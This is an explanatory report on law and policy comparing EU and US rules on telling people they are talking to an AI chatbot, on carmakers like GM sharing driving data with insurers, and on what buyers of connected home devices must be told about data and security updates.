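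The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) let providers choose the form of the notice, within limits. It is not enough to include a sentence in the terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant", or state that "Services on this website use AI". The chatbot must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. The guidelines do not bind courts. The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is the same as for failing to give the notice of use required by Article 26, and is lower for small companies.

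#### When is it obvious?

A provider can omit the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. The Commission reads this exception very narrowly, limiting it to cases where almost no doubt remains. It argues that people can know chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) supports this. Participants held simultaneous five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine, then tried to pick the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a human persona, participants picked it as the person 73% of the time.

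The Commission's examples of systems that need no notice because they are obviously machines are mostly professional tools, such as a code-review chatbot available only to software developers. It also exempts computer-controlled characters in some single-player games. A website's helpdesk chatbot needs a notice, and so does a robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a real animal.

Under the guidelines, a provider cannot rely on the obviousness exception if vulnerable people, such as children, might use the system and find it less obvious that they are dealing with a machine. This rules out the exception for almost every consumer chatbot. Yet the guidelines also exempt AI built into home appliances if it only helps to operate the appliance, even though children live with these appliances too. The Commission presumably thinks nobody will mistake an appliance for a person. That is sensible,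 but it means the Commission has to judge obviousness by the product as well as by the audience.

#### Voice assistants and agents

For voice assistants, the guidelines suggest a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant", and do not accept a distinctive tone as a substitute.

A call centre that combines software and people can be harder to classify. If an employee reads the software's suggestions and answers the customer herself, the customer is talking to a person, so the provider owes no notice. The provider still owes the notice if the software answers and an employee can step in. Like California's rule on human involvement in automated decisions, the test depends on what the employee actually does.

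AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, also talk to people who never chose to use them. Under the guidelines, an agent that phones a hairdresser to book an appointment must tell the receptionist that it is an AI system and on whose behalf it is calling. The developer cannot know whom the agent will contact, and must therefore build the agent to disclose this whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. An exchange between two agents needs no notice if no person is meant to see the output. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at important steps, such as when it asks them to authorise a purchase.

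Naming the user is useful because a receptionist who hears only "I am an AI" doesn't know who will be responsible for a missed appointment. But Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, so a developer could reasonably argue that the Commission has added a duty the legislators did not write.

### Marks and labels on content

Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read, such as a watermark or metadata, and to provide a way to detect the mark. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the 2026 amendment that delayed the high-risk duties postponed only this part of Article 50. Generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. An existing chatbot that also generates pictures therefore needed its notice in August but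 could wait until December to mark the pictures.

Most people will never notice these marks. To find one, a viewer has to suspect the video and run it through a detection tool, and the mark has to have survived editing. The Act requires marks to be robust only as far as technically feasible.

Deployers are responsible for visible labels. A company that uses a deep fake of a celebrity in an advertisement must disclose that the content is artificial. Someone who makes a deep fake for purely personal purposes does not have to label it, even if they post it on social media. A platform that only distributes the video has no duty under Article 50. AI-generated text needs a label only if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, it needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the guidelines, a superficial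 grammar check does not count as a review.

A separate duty applies to software that uses biometric data to infer people's emotions or sort them into categories. Deployers must tell the people exposed to it that it is operating, but need not tell them what it inferred.

### Three American triggers

Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, as amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it if the consumer makes a clear and unambiguous request. Members of licensed professions must disclose it at the start, without being asked, if the interaction is high-risk, for example because the software collects health data and gives personal medical advice. A second Utah law, passed in 2025, requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI before first use, after any gap of more than seven days, and whenever a user asks. Neither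 law has separate duties towards minors.

Telling people they are talking to a chatbot only when they ask spares those who don't care from the notice, but it fails those who need it most, because someone who is sure she is talking to a person has no reason to ask.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the act, excludes customer service bots and most smart speakers. An operator must notify users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it is. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies may want to give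 the notice anyway because users can sue. An injured user can claim at least $1,000 per violation.

Colorado's HB 26-1263, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 together with the state's law on automated decisions, has no such test. It covers publicly available AI that primarily simulates human conversation, and operators must tell every user that it is AI. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules would exempt a chatbot that only performs a bounded task, such as giving the status of an order. *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026), by the advocacy group Healthier Colorado, puts the penalty at $20,000 per violation.

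| Law | What triggers the notice | When adults see it | Extra notice for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Direct interaction with AI, unless obvious | At the start; reminders in riskier settings | Child-friendly wording; reminders likely |
| Utah, general rule | A clear question from the consumer | After the question | None |
| California, SB 243 as passed | A reasonable person would be misled | No fixed time | Always told; reminder every three hours |
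| Colorado, HB 26-1263 with the August draft | Any use of a covered service | First use each day, then every three hours or a permanent label; also when asked | Permanent label on screens; repeated audio notice on devices without one |

#### Minors

California and Colorado both require much more than notices to protect minors. California's SB 243 requires reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), a summary of the enacted law, Colorado operators must also take measures to stop the chatbot from simulating emotional dependence on a minor, and may not offer minors points or rewards to keep them chatting. They must give minors or their parents tools to manage privacy and account settings.

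These duties depend on knowing who is a minor. SB 243 covers only users whom the operator "knows" to be minors, which gives a company little reason to find out. Colorado requires operators to estimate users' ages, and its draft rules bar them from relying only on users' own statements or from making an identity document the only option. California closed the gap in SB 243 in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the act requires operators to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. The second option spares adults an age check, but it would also give them a chatbot designed for minors.

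### What people do when they know

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu, 2019) reports a field experiment in which a financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, using either a voice chatbot or a human employee. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same script.

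Disclosure can lead customers to turn down offers, which gives companies an obvious motive to hide their chatbots. That motive is a good argument for a legal duty to disclose, but the refusals do not establish that disclosure left customers better off. Some may have turned down a useful offer out of prejudice against machines, while others may have avoided a loan they did not need. The evidence also comes from older technology, and customers who now use chatbots every day might react less strongly.

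People also value emotional support less when they believe it comes from a machine. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote the responses, but participants who were told that a person had written them rated them as more empathetic and supportive than did participants who believed they came from AI.

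Disclosure seems to matter much less when a machine is trying to change someone's mind. Boissin and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 955 people (*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, 2025). Each participant described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief, and a language model argued against it with facts. The researchers presented the model to some participants as an AI tool and to others as a human expert. The conversations reduced confidence in the beliefs, and the size of the reduction did not differ significantly between the two groups.

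Gallegos and colleagues found much the same for written messages in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. The arguments moved opinions by nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale. The labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the arguments were, although more than nine in ten participants who saw a label believed it.

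These results cast doubt on the Commission's expectation that the notice will help people avoid relying too much on AI. People who know they are talking to a machine may buy less from it and feel less comforted by it, but still accept its arguments. That is harmless if the arguments are sound, as they generally were in the conspiracy experiment. But the phone customer may get a confident answer that is wrong, and neither persuasion experiment tested whether a label helps people notice such an error.

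### How often to remind people

The Commission considers one prominent notice enough in most cases, but it expects periodic reminders where users are vulnerable or distressed, might become attached to the chatbot, or want advice on matters such as health or money. When a companion chatbot remembers personal details, a notice shown in the first conversation may have little effect after months of use. Reminders are also easier to justify for voice products, which have no screen for a permanent label.

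The main objection is that people stop noticing messages they see constantly. The guidelines call this risk "banner blindness". An early version of California's bill, described in a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, required a notice for all users at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours. The enacted version kept the three-hour reminder only for users known to be minors. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires that reminder for all users.

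Laestadius and Campos-Castillo raise a more serious objection in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026). They argue that people who seek out a companion chatbot usually know that it is not human, and that reminding a lonely person that their only source of support is a machine could make them feel more alone. The study of empathy makes this plausible, since the same words comforted people less when they believed that AI had written them. But a single response in an experiment is very different from months with a companion. The argument supports testing reminders on isolated users before requiring them more strongly than it supports dropping them.

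The three-hour interval is hard to defend on either view. A teenager who chats for two and a half hours every evening would spend more than 17 hours a week with a chatbot and might never see California's reminder. Colorado's draft is meant to prevent this by treating regular exchanges as one continuous interaction, even if they include pauses or span separate chats. Another factor under the draft would be whether a company has tested that users of voice products understand the notice, which is a better standard than a timer.

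California's reminder combines two messages, that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. The suggestion to take a break may matter more to users who already know they are talking to a machine. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, presumably knew this. SB 1119, which is named after him, limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the act.

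## Connected cars: driving data that reaches insurers

In 2022, Kenn Dahl, who owned a software company near Seattle, saw his car insurance premium rise by 21%, although he had never caused an accident. He discovered only afterwards that his car had been sharing data about his driving. Other insurers also quoted him high prices, and an agent told him that one factor was his report from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a data broker that compiles files on drivers and sells reports to insurers.

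*Automakers Are Sharing Consumers’ Driving Behavior With Insurance Companies* (Hill, The New York Times, March 2024) describes the 258-page file that a driver named Dahl requested and received from LexisNexis. More than 130 pages listed 640 trips that he or his wife had taken in their leased Chevrolet Bolt over six months, with the times, distances and any speeding, hard braking or sharp acceleration. The file listed the car's maker, General Motors (GM), as the source. Eight insurers had asked LexisNexis about him in the previous month.

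### Three screens at the dealership

GM collected this kind of data through Smart Driver, a feature of its OnStar connected services. Most customers signed up at the dealership while buying a car. The Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint*, issued in January 2026, describes three screens:

1. The first asked the buyer to accept the OnStar terms and GM's privacy statement. Anyone who tried to decline saw a warning that all services would stop, including automatic crash response.
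2. The second asked for a single "yes" to two unrelated things, Smart Driver and alerts about matters such as low tyre pressure. Buyers could not accept one without the other.
3. The third summarised the buyer's choices. It listed "Notifications" but did not mention Smart Driver, so even a buyer who took the printout home would have had no record of enrolling.

According to the complaint, the consent screens did not mention that GM would sell the data. GM presented Smart Driver as a game with badges and "streaks", and told drivers it collected the data to show them their own driving activity. Its privacy statement mentioned insurers only where the driver had chosen a service from them or authorised them to request data. The FTC argues that a reasonable driver would have expected GM to ask again before sharing anything. In a class action by drivers, GM relies on its user terms, according to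 The Dispute Index's *GM defends driver-data sharing; consumers dispute consent* (2026). That defence looks weak on this point, because a clause about services the driver has asked for hardly covers selling the data to any insurer that wants it.

Dealers had a reason to hurry customers through the enrolment screens. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports state allegations that employees earned bonuses for enrolling customers and that GM ranked dealerships by enrolment numbers. GM also told more than 370,000 enrolled drivers that they were not enrolled. It later removed them from the programme without telling them about the mistake, and allegedly left the data it had already sold with the brokers and insurers.

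GM's location data went to other buyers as well. The Federal Trade Commission alleges that GM recorded the position of about nine million vehicles every three seconds and licensed the data for purposes such as analysing outdoor advertising. The records were precise enough to follow one car as it circled a hospital's parking garage.

### From braking to a premium

GM agreed in December 2016 to supply Smart Driver data to Verisk, another broker, and signed a contract with LexisNexis in August 2019. GM sent both companies names, vehicle identification numbers and individual driving events. LexisNexis turned the events into a risk score, which its spokesman described to Hill as "one factor of many" for insurers. Other carmakers also supplied data to LexisNexis. MediaPost's *Automakers Share Driving Data With Insurance Companies* lists Kia, Subaru and Mitsubishi as contributors to the LexisNexis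 exchange of "consumer-approved" data.

No one told drivers at this stage, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) did not require anyone to. The Act lets a broker sell a report to an insurer that is assessing a customer, without the customer's consent. The insurer must send the customer an adverse action notice only if the report leads it to refuse cover or charge more. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a new customer's first premium counts as charging more if it is higher than it would have been without the report. According to the FTC's complaint, many GM drivers first learned about their files from these notices.

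The notice does not have to explain the price. The FCRA requires disclosure of a score and its key factors only for credit scores, and a driving score is not one. The right to see one's file does not cover risk scores either. Dahl could therefore see the records of 640 trips without learning which ones had counted against him. OQ, the German borrower, by contrast, knew her score but not the factors behind it.

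GM, LexisNexis and the insurer may each have had only part of the explanation. GM knew how someone had driven the Bolt, but not how LexisNexis or the insurer interpreted the data. LexisNexis could explain its score, but not how much weight the insurer gave it. Only the insurer could say how much of the 21% increase was due to driving data, and it might not have known how LexisNexis calculated the score. Car insurance prices were rising across the US in 2022, so part of the increase may have had nothing to do with Dahl's driving. For many GM drivers, however, the data did help set the price, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison wins $7.1M from General Motors*, 2026).

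### Why the broker and the carmaker faced different laws

The FCRA applies to companies that regularly assemble information about consumers, financial or otherwise, and supply it to others for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. LexisNexis and Verisk compiled driving events into reports for insurers, so they were consumer reporting agencies and their reports were consumer reports. Dahl therefore had a right to his file, and drivers could dispute errors in theirs.

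GM recorded the events first-hand and passed them on. The FCRA treats a company that does this as a supplier of information, which must not knowingly report false data and must investigate disputes. The Act does not require it to ask the driver's permission or say where the data will go. No other federal statute set a consent procedure for car data, and Washington, Dahl's home state, had no general privacy act in 2022. The FTC therefore used its general power over unfair and deceptive practices.

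The FTC's deception claim against GM is easier to prove than its unfairness claim. GM told drivers that Smart Driver would help them assess their own driving but did not tell them it sold their data to brokers, which would have mattered to anyone deciding whether to enrol. The unfairness claim goes further by treating the collection and sale of the data without express consent as unlawful in itself. Drivers lost privacy and sometimes money, and could not avoid the harm because they did not know about it. GM settled, so no court has ruled on this argument.

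### What GM must do now

The Federal Trade Commission announced a proposed settlement with GM in January 2025 and issued the final order on 13 January 2026. The *Decision and Order* bars GM from giving driving or location data to any consumer reporting agency for five years. GM pays no fine and neither admits nor denies the allegations.

The rest of the order lasts 20 years. GM must get a driver's express consent before it collects, uses or shares this data, with exceptions for purposes such as emergency response and safety research. The request must be separate from the terms of service and state what data GM will collect and for what purpose. GM can either name the recipients or list their categories with a link to a page of names. Each unrelated feature needs its own consent, so GM can't use the old second screen. GM also may not penalise someone for refusing by making the car work less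 well.

GM had until mid-July to set up the consent procedure and delete most of its old data. Drivers can request a copy of their data, have it deleted and, if their car has the technology, switch off location tracking. In a statement on the settlement, GM said the new measures go "above and beyond existing law". That description fits the consent rules, since no federal statute spells them out for car data, but it doesn't rebut the deception claim.

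The order has a gap that could matter to drivers like Dahl. It bars GM from disclosing data to consumer reporting agencies, but GM could still send data directly to an insurer with the driver's consent. A carmaker's report of its own dealings with a customer is probably not a consumer report, so an insurer that raised a premium because of it might not have to give the driver the FCRA notice. Drivers might therefore get less information when their premiums rose, even though they would be better informed when signing up.

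### The state cases

In October 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle claims by 36 attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing. *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that GM must now get drivers' express consent, much as the FTC order requires. *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Oregon's complaint, GM made more than $20 million selling the data to the two brokers. The states also allege that GM said its insurance discount programme would share only anonymous data, while it sold identifiable data on everyone enrolled in Smart Driver.

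The $220 million GM will pay to settle the states' privacy claims is up to eleven times what it earned from selling driving data, which should deter other carmakers. But the money goes to the states, and it comes to only about $21 for each of the nearly 10.3 million drivers reported in Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*.

California had reached its own settlement with General Motors in May, for $12.75 million. It was the largest fine under the state's privacy law, according to Bloomberg Law's *General Motors to Pay $12 Million to End Driver Data Probe* (2026). The settlement still needed a court's approval when the state announced it. The case was the attorney general's first action under the part of the law that limits how companies use personal data. A company can violate those limits even if it fully discloses what it does with the data.

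Texas sued GM in August 2024 under its law against deceptive trade practices. The state alleges that dealers led buyers to believe they had to enrol in OnStar, according to Claims Journal's *Texas Sues GM for Allegedly Violating Drivers’ Privacy* (2024). It wants a jury trial, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and deletion of the data. The case was still ongoing in late October 2026, Smalley reports.

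Texas also sued the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity in January 2025 over data collected from phones. The state alleges that they paid app makers millions of dollars to install tracking software and built a database on more than 45 million Americans. WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025) lists claims under the state's privacy act, data broker law and insurance code. Drivers could see an OnStar button in the car, but people using an unrelated app had little reason to connect it with an insurer.

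That April, the trial judge dismissed Allstate and Arity from the case because neither was based in Texas, without ruling on whether they had broken the law. The appeals court seemed split at a hearing on 21 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026).

Drivers have also brought class actions. In April 2026 a federal judge in Georgia allowed most claims against GM, LexisNexis and Verisk to proceed. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers' Data* (2026) reports that these include FCRA claims against the brokers and a Federal Wiretap Act claim against GM. If the wiretap claim succeeds, a federal statute will apply to the carmaker's own data collection.

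In a similar case against Allstate and Arity in Illinois, a judge dismissed some claims and let others continue. According to Cities 92.9, drivers cannot use state law to challenge premiums in places where Allstate had to file its rates with a regulator. So a regulator may have reviewed the pricing formula while the customer has no explanation of the premium and no way to contest it in court.

### The same car in Europe

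If Dahl had leased the same car in Munich, a single button for tyre alerts and data sales would not have met the GDPR's definition of consent, a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. The FTC's order uses almost the same words. Even if GM claimed another legal basis, such as its legitimate interests, EU rules on electronic privacy separately require consent for reading data from a connected device unless the data is needed for a service the user asked for, and GM can provide safety tips without selling a driver's trip data to a broker.

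LexisNexis, the broker, would also have had to contact Dahl. A controller that gets personal data from someone else must normally inform the person within a month, so he should have heard from LexisNexis long before his premium rose. He could have asked each company for his data, including the risk score that US law let LexisNexis withhold, and asked GM exactly who had received his data. The EU Data Act adds rights over the data that the car generates.

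Dahl's right to an explanation of the premium would be less certain. The right from CK's case would apply only if the insurer's software set the price without real human involvement and the effect on Dahl was similar in seriousness to a legal one. A 21% increase for insurance that drivers must have is more serious than an extra €21 for running shoes, but he could still buy cover. A driver whose insurer cancelled the policy would have a much stronger claim. If the score was only one of many factors, LexisNexis could also argue that the insurer did not draw strongly on it, and that LexisNexis therefore made no decision itself. The AI Act would not help, because its list of high-risk systems does not include car insurance.

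European law would have given Dahl several chances to keep his data from reaching an insurer. But if his premium had gone up anyway, he might have known little more about why than he did in Seattle.

### Should driving determine the price?

Insurers have a reasonable case for using this data. They already price by age, address and, in most US states, credit history. Speed and braking are more closely connected with accidents and more within the driver's control. Allstate argues that Arity helps people get "the most accurate auto insurance price" after they consent, according to Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025). Many insurers offer discounts to customers who agree to a tracking device or phone app, according to ZDNET.

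Such discounts put pressure on people who refuse to share their data. An insurer might cover 100 careful drivers who each cost it $600 a year and 100 risky ones who each cost $1,400. If it cannot tell them apart, it has to charge everyone $1,000 to cover its costs. If 60 of the careful drivers then share their data and pay $600, the average cost of the other 140 drivers rises to about $1,171. A careful driver who wants privacy now pays $171 more than before, and this increase grows as more careful drivers sign up. However, risky drivers also pay more of their own costs, which is the purpose of the system.

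Critics also doubt that the data measures careful driving. In the Georgia case, the drivers call the information "inaccurate, flawed, and materially misleading" in their complaint, published by their lawyers at CPM Legal. A hard stop may mean that a driver was following too closely or that a child ran into the road. One June morning, Dahl's car covered 7.33 miles in 18 minutes, with two hard brakes and two rapid accelerations. That is an average of 24 miles an hour, which suggests town traffic, but his file did not show where the car had been. It also did not distinguish his driving from his wife's. The plaintiffs in the Illinois case allege that Arity reported data on people who were not driving, according to the National Law Review.

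Insurers could address some of these objections with better measurement, but that would require more surveillance. For example, an insurer would need location data or perhaps a camera to know why a driver braked.

The secrecy is harder to defend, even by the insurers' own reasoning, because charging for hard braking can make people drive more gently only if they know about the charge. GM's customers thought they were collecting badges. California's attorney general maintains that state law bars insurers there from using such data to set rates, according to The Law Reporters' *GM to Pay $12.75 Million to Settle California Driver Privacy Investigation*. That protects Californians from an insurance bill like Dahl's, but it also prevents careful drivers from using the data to get a discount.

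## Connected home devices: what buyers must be told

Someone who buys a connected television or doorbell in the EU has a right to know, before paying, what data the device can generate and how to access it. The US has no general equivalent. Most duties there have come from cases that the FTC and state attorneys general have brought against individual companies, such as GM.

Suppose a man in Lyon buys a smart television and a video doorbell in December 2026, and his sister in Dallas buys the same products that week.

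### What the shop in Lyon has to disclose

The EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. It puts the duty on the seller, so the shop must inform the man even though it neither designed the doorbell nor receives its data. The official text on EUR-Lex treats the device separately from any "related service", such as the app that shows who is at the door. The app's provider owes him further information before he agrees to its terms. With invented details, he might read this:

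| What the Data Act requires | What he might read |
|---|---|
| Device: type, format and estimated volume of data | Video clips, motion readings and battery level, in common file formats; about 4.5 GB a month |
| Device: whether it can generate data continuously and in real time | Yes for the battery level; video only when something moves |
| Device: where it can store data, and for how long | On a remote server, for 30 days |
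| Device: how to access, retrieve or erase data | In the app, under "My data" |
| App: who will hold the data and for what purposes | The manufacturer, to run the service and improve motion detection |
| App: whether others may use the data | No |
| App: how to share the data, stop sharing and complain | In the app; complaints go to the national authority |

The data volume of 150 megabytes a day assumes 20 clips, each lasting 30 seconds at 2 megabits a second. This is useful to the buyer if he pays for mobile data, but he can't learn from it that a month of clips shows when he leaves for work and who visits him. The recital on this duty, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 24*, suggests adding data structures, vocabularies and classification schemes to the information provided. These could be useful to a repair company but would hardly help someone choose a doorbell.

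The same duty covers the television, but viewing data has stronger protection. EU privacy rules require the manufacturer to get the buyer's consent before it recognises what they watch and sells the results to advertisers.

### Getting the data out

After the purchase, a buyer who cannot access the data directly can request it from the company that holds it. The company must provide it free of charge, without undue delay and in the same quality as its own copy. The buyer can also have the data sent to a repair firm or a rival app, but not to the large platforms that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, such as Amazon. The company may not use manipulative menus to discourage these requests.

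The company can withhold trade secrets if the buyer does not agree to measures that keep them confidential. In exceptional cases it can refuse even if the buyer agrees, when disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage. It must give the buyer written reasons and notify a national authority, and the buyer can complain to that authority. This protects the buyer less than the trade secret procedure from CK's case, because the company makes the decision itself and reports the refusal afterwards. Devices from small independent manufacturers are exempt from all these duties.

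The Act now also requires devices placed on the EU market after 12 September 2026 to be designed so that users can easily access their data by default, and directly "where relevant and technically feasible". In EU product law, such a date normally applies to each individual item. If an importer supplied one doorbell to a shop in August and an identical one in October, only the October doorbell has to comply, and a buyer could not tell them apart on the shelf. Manufacturers can still have a doorbell send all its data to a server, provided the owner can easily get it from there.

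*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus would amend the Data Act as well as the GDPR. The Commission's proposal would not change what buyers must be told before sale, but it would let companies refuse access to data if trade secrets might leak to countries that protect them less well. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states also want stronger protection for trade secrets. Stronger protection would make little difference to someone who wants battery readings, but it could obstruct a researcher who wants to know how the device's software behaves. The changes are not close to adoption. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv (2026) reported on 7 December that a split in the centre-right EPP, the European Parliament's largest group, has paused negotiations there.

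### An end date for updates

Neither of the Data Act's lists includes security updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will cover them when it becomes fully applicable on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to state clearly, at the time of purchase, the month and year support ends, according to Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Prighter's *Annex II* lists other information that must come with the product, including how to install updates and how to remove personal data before getting rid of the device.

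Manufacturers must support a product for at least five years, unless people will probably use it for less time. They must also take users' reasonable expectations into account, according to the text reproduced by Springlex (2024). Many people expect a television to last longer than five years, so five years of support would often be too short.

An end date is more useful than a promise of "five years of updates". The support period starts when the product reaches the market, so a doorbell that spends ten months in a warehouse has four years and two months left when it is sold. Buyers can also use the date to compare prices. If one doorbell costs €120 and has five years of support left, and another costs €150 and has eight, the first costs €24 per supported year and the second €18.75.

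The man in Lyon is buying his doorbell a year too early for this, but one part of the Cyber Resilience Act already covers it. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, even in products sold before that date. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026), they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. They should also inform affected users and, where needed, tell them how to limit the damage. Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

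The Council of the EU wants to simplify cyber incident reporting as part of the Digital Omnibus. The change would affect what companies send to authorities, and buyers would still be told at the time of purchase when support ends.

### In Dallas, the duties come from lawsuits

No general US federal statute requires a retailer to explain a connected device's data practices before selling it. State privacy laws may require the manufacturer to publish a privacy notice, but buyers would have to look for it. Their best protection is the law against deceptive and unfair practices, which has shaped disclosure for these products mainly through three FTC cases.

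In 2017 the television manufacturer Vizio agreed to pay $2.2 million to settle a case brought by the FTC and New Jersey. They alleged that software in 11 million televisions recorded what people watched, second by second, whether it came from cable, a streaming device or a DVD. Vizio sold the viewing histories to advertisers and others. The tracking setting was called "Smart Interactivity", and its description mentioned programme offers and suggestions but not the tracking. The settlement requires Vizio to disclose the collection and sharing prominently, outside its privacy policy, and to get express consent.

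The FTC's acting chair, Maureen Ohlhausen, supported the settlement but doubted whether sharing viewing histories causes the substantial injury that an unfairness claim requires, and she wanted the agency to examine this. Her doubt is reasonable, since the harm from an advertiser knowing what someone watches is harder to value than a 21% rise in a car insurance premium. The deception claim does not require proof of substantial injury.

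In May 2023, the FTC announced two cases against Amazon, one of them involving its subsidiary Ring, which makes video doorbells and cameras. The FTC alleged that Ring had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and had used videos to train algorithms without consent. One employee viewed thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring's terms of service claimed a right to use recordings for product development, but the FTC objected that the company had buried this in dense legal text. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

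The other case concerned Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The FTC and the Justice Department alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and kept written transcripts after parents asked it to delete the recordings. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to tell users how it keeps and deletes this data. It denied breaking the law in either case.

#### The same complaint, eight years later

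These orders bind only the companies that agreed to them. In December 2025, Texas sued Samsung, LG, Sony, Hisense and TCL over the kind of tracking that Vizio paid a settlement over in 2017. Samsung has long been the market leader (Brodkin, 2025, *Texas sues biggest TV makers*). The televisions allegedly capture the screen every 500 milliseconds, according to Compliance Hub's *Texas Sues Five Major TV Manufacturers Over Smart TV Surveillance Without Consent*. At that rate, four hours of viewing would produce 28,800 captures.

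Texas alleges that the companies switched the tracking on by default or steered people into accepting it through confusing setup screens and dense disclosures, according to SlashGear's *Texas Sues Major Smart TV Companies Over Spying Software Claims*. The state does not claim that they disclosed nothing. No court had tested these allegations when SlashGear reported them. One complaint accuses Sony of monitoring what people play from game consoles and Blu-ray players as well as the television programmes they watch, according to MediaPost's *Texas Sues Smart TV Companies Over Privacy*.

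Texas soon obtained an order that made Hisense switch off the tracking for Texans, according to Lon.TV's *Texas Files Suit Against Smart TV Makers Over Spying Features*. Samsung settled on 26 February 2026. It agreed to stop collecting this viewing data without Texans' express consent and to update its televisions with new disclosures, according to Zuberi (2026), in *Texas AG, Samsung Reach Agreement on Smart TV Data Collection*. Bloomberg Government's *Samsung Updates Privacy Notice to End Paxton TV Spying Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the consent screens must be clear and conspicuous.

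Under the agreement, buyers of Samsung devices should see a clear request during setup. The agreement does not apply to other brands or to Samsung devices bought in Oklahoma. Buyers in Oklahoma would see the same request only if Samsung decided that one setup screen for the whole country was simpler.

### 184 products and a missing date

She would also struggle to find out how long her doorbell will get updates. FTC staff looked for this information on the manufacturers' web pages for 184 connected products, including hearing aids, security cameras and door locks. Nearly 89% of the pages did not give it, according to *Smart device makers' failure to provide software updates may leave you smarting*, a paper the FTC published in November 2024.

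The staff then tried basic internet searches but still couldn't find how long 124 of the products, or 67%, would get software updates, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Staff Report Highlights Lack of Transparency on Software Update Durations*. MyChesCo counts 161 product pages without this information, which would be 87.5%, slightly below the FTC's figure. Companies had published the information for only about a third of the products, and by either count, buyers had to leave the product page to find it for most of those.

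The study measured what companies published, so it does not show whether they stopped updates early. A manufacturer that promises nothing may still support its doorbells for ten years. But the buyer has no way of knowing, and a lock or camera without updates can become insecure or stop working.

According to Mondaq's *FTC report on product support for smart devices suggests future enforcement push*, FTC staff thought this silence might already be unlawful, "depending on the facts". It could breach the FTC's general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, or a federal statute that requires companies to show buyers the terms of a written warranty before sale. The warranty statute looks less useful, because a manufacturer can offer a warranty on the hardware without promising updates. European law may help the sister more than either US rule. From December 2027, a company that sells the same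 doorbell in Lyon and Dallas will need to publish an end date for support in Lyon, and publishing it in Dallas too would cost almost nothing.

#### A label that has not arrived

In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for wireless consumer products that meet the agency's security standards. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) compares it to the Energy Star label for efficient appliances. A QR code next to the mark would link to a public register with details, including how long the manufacturer promises to provide updates.

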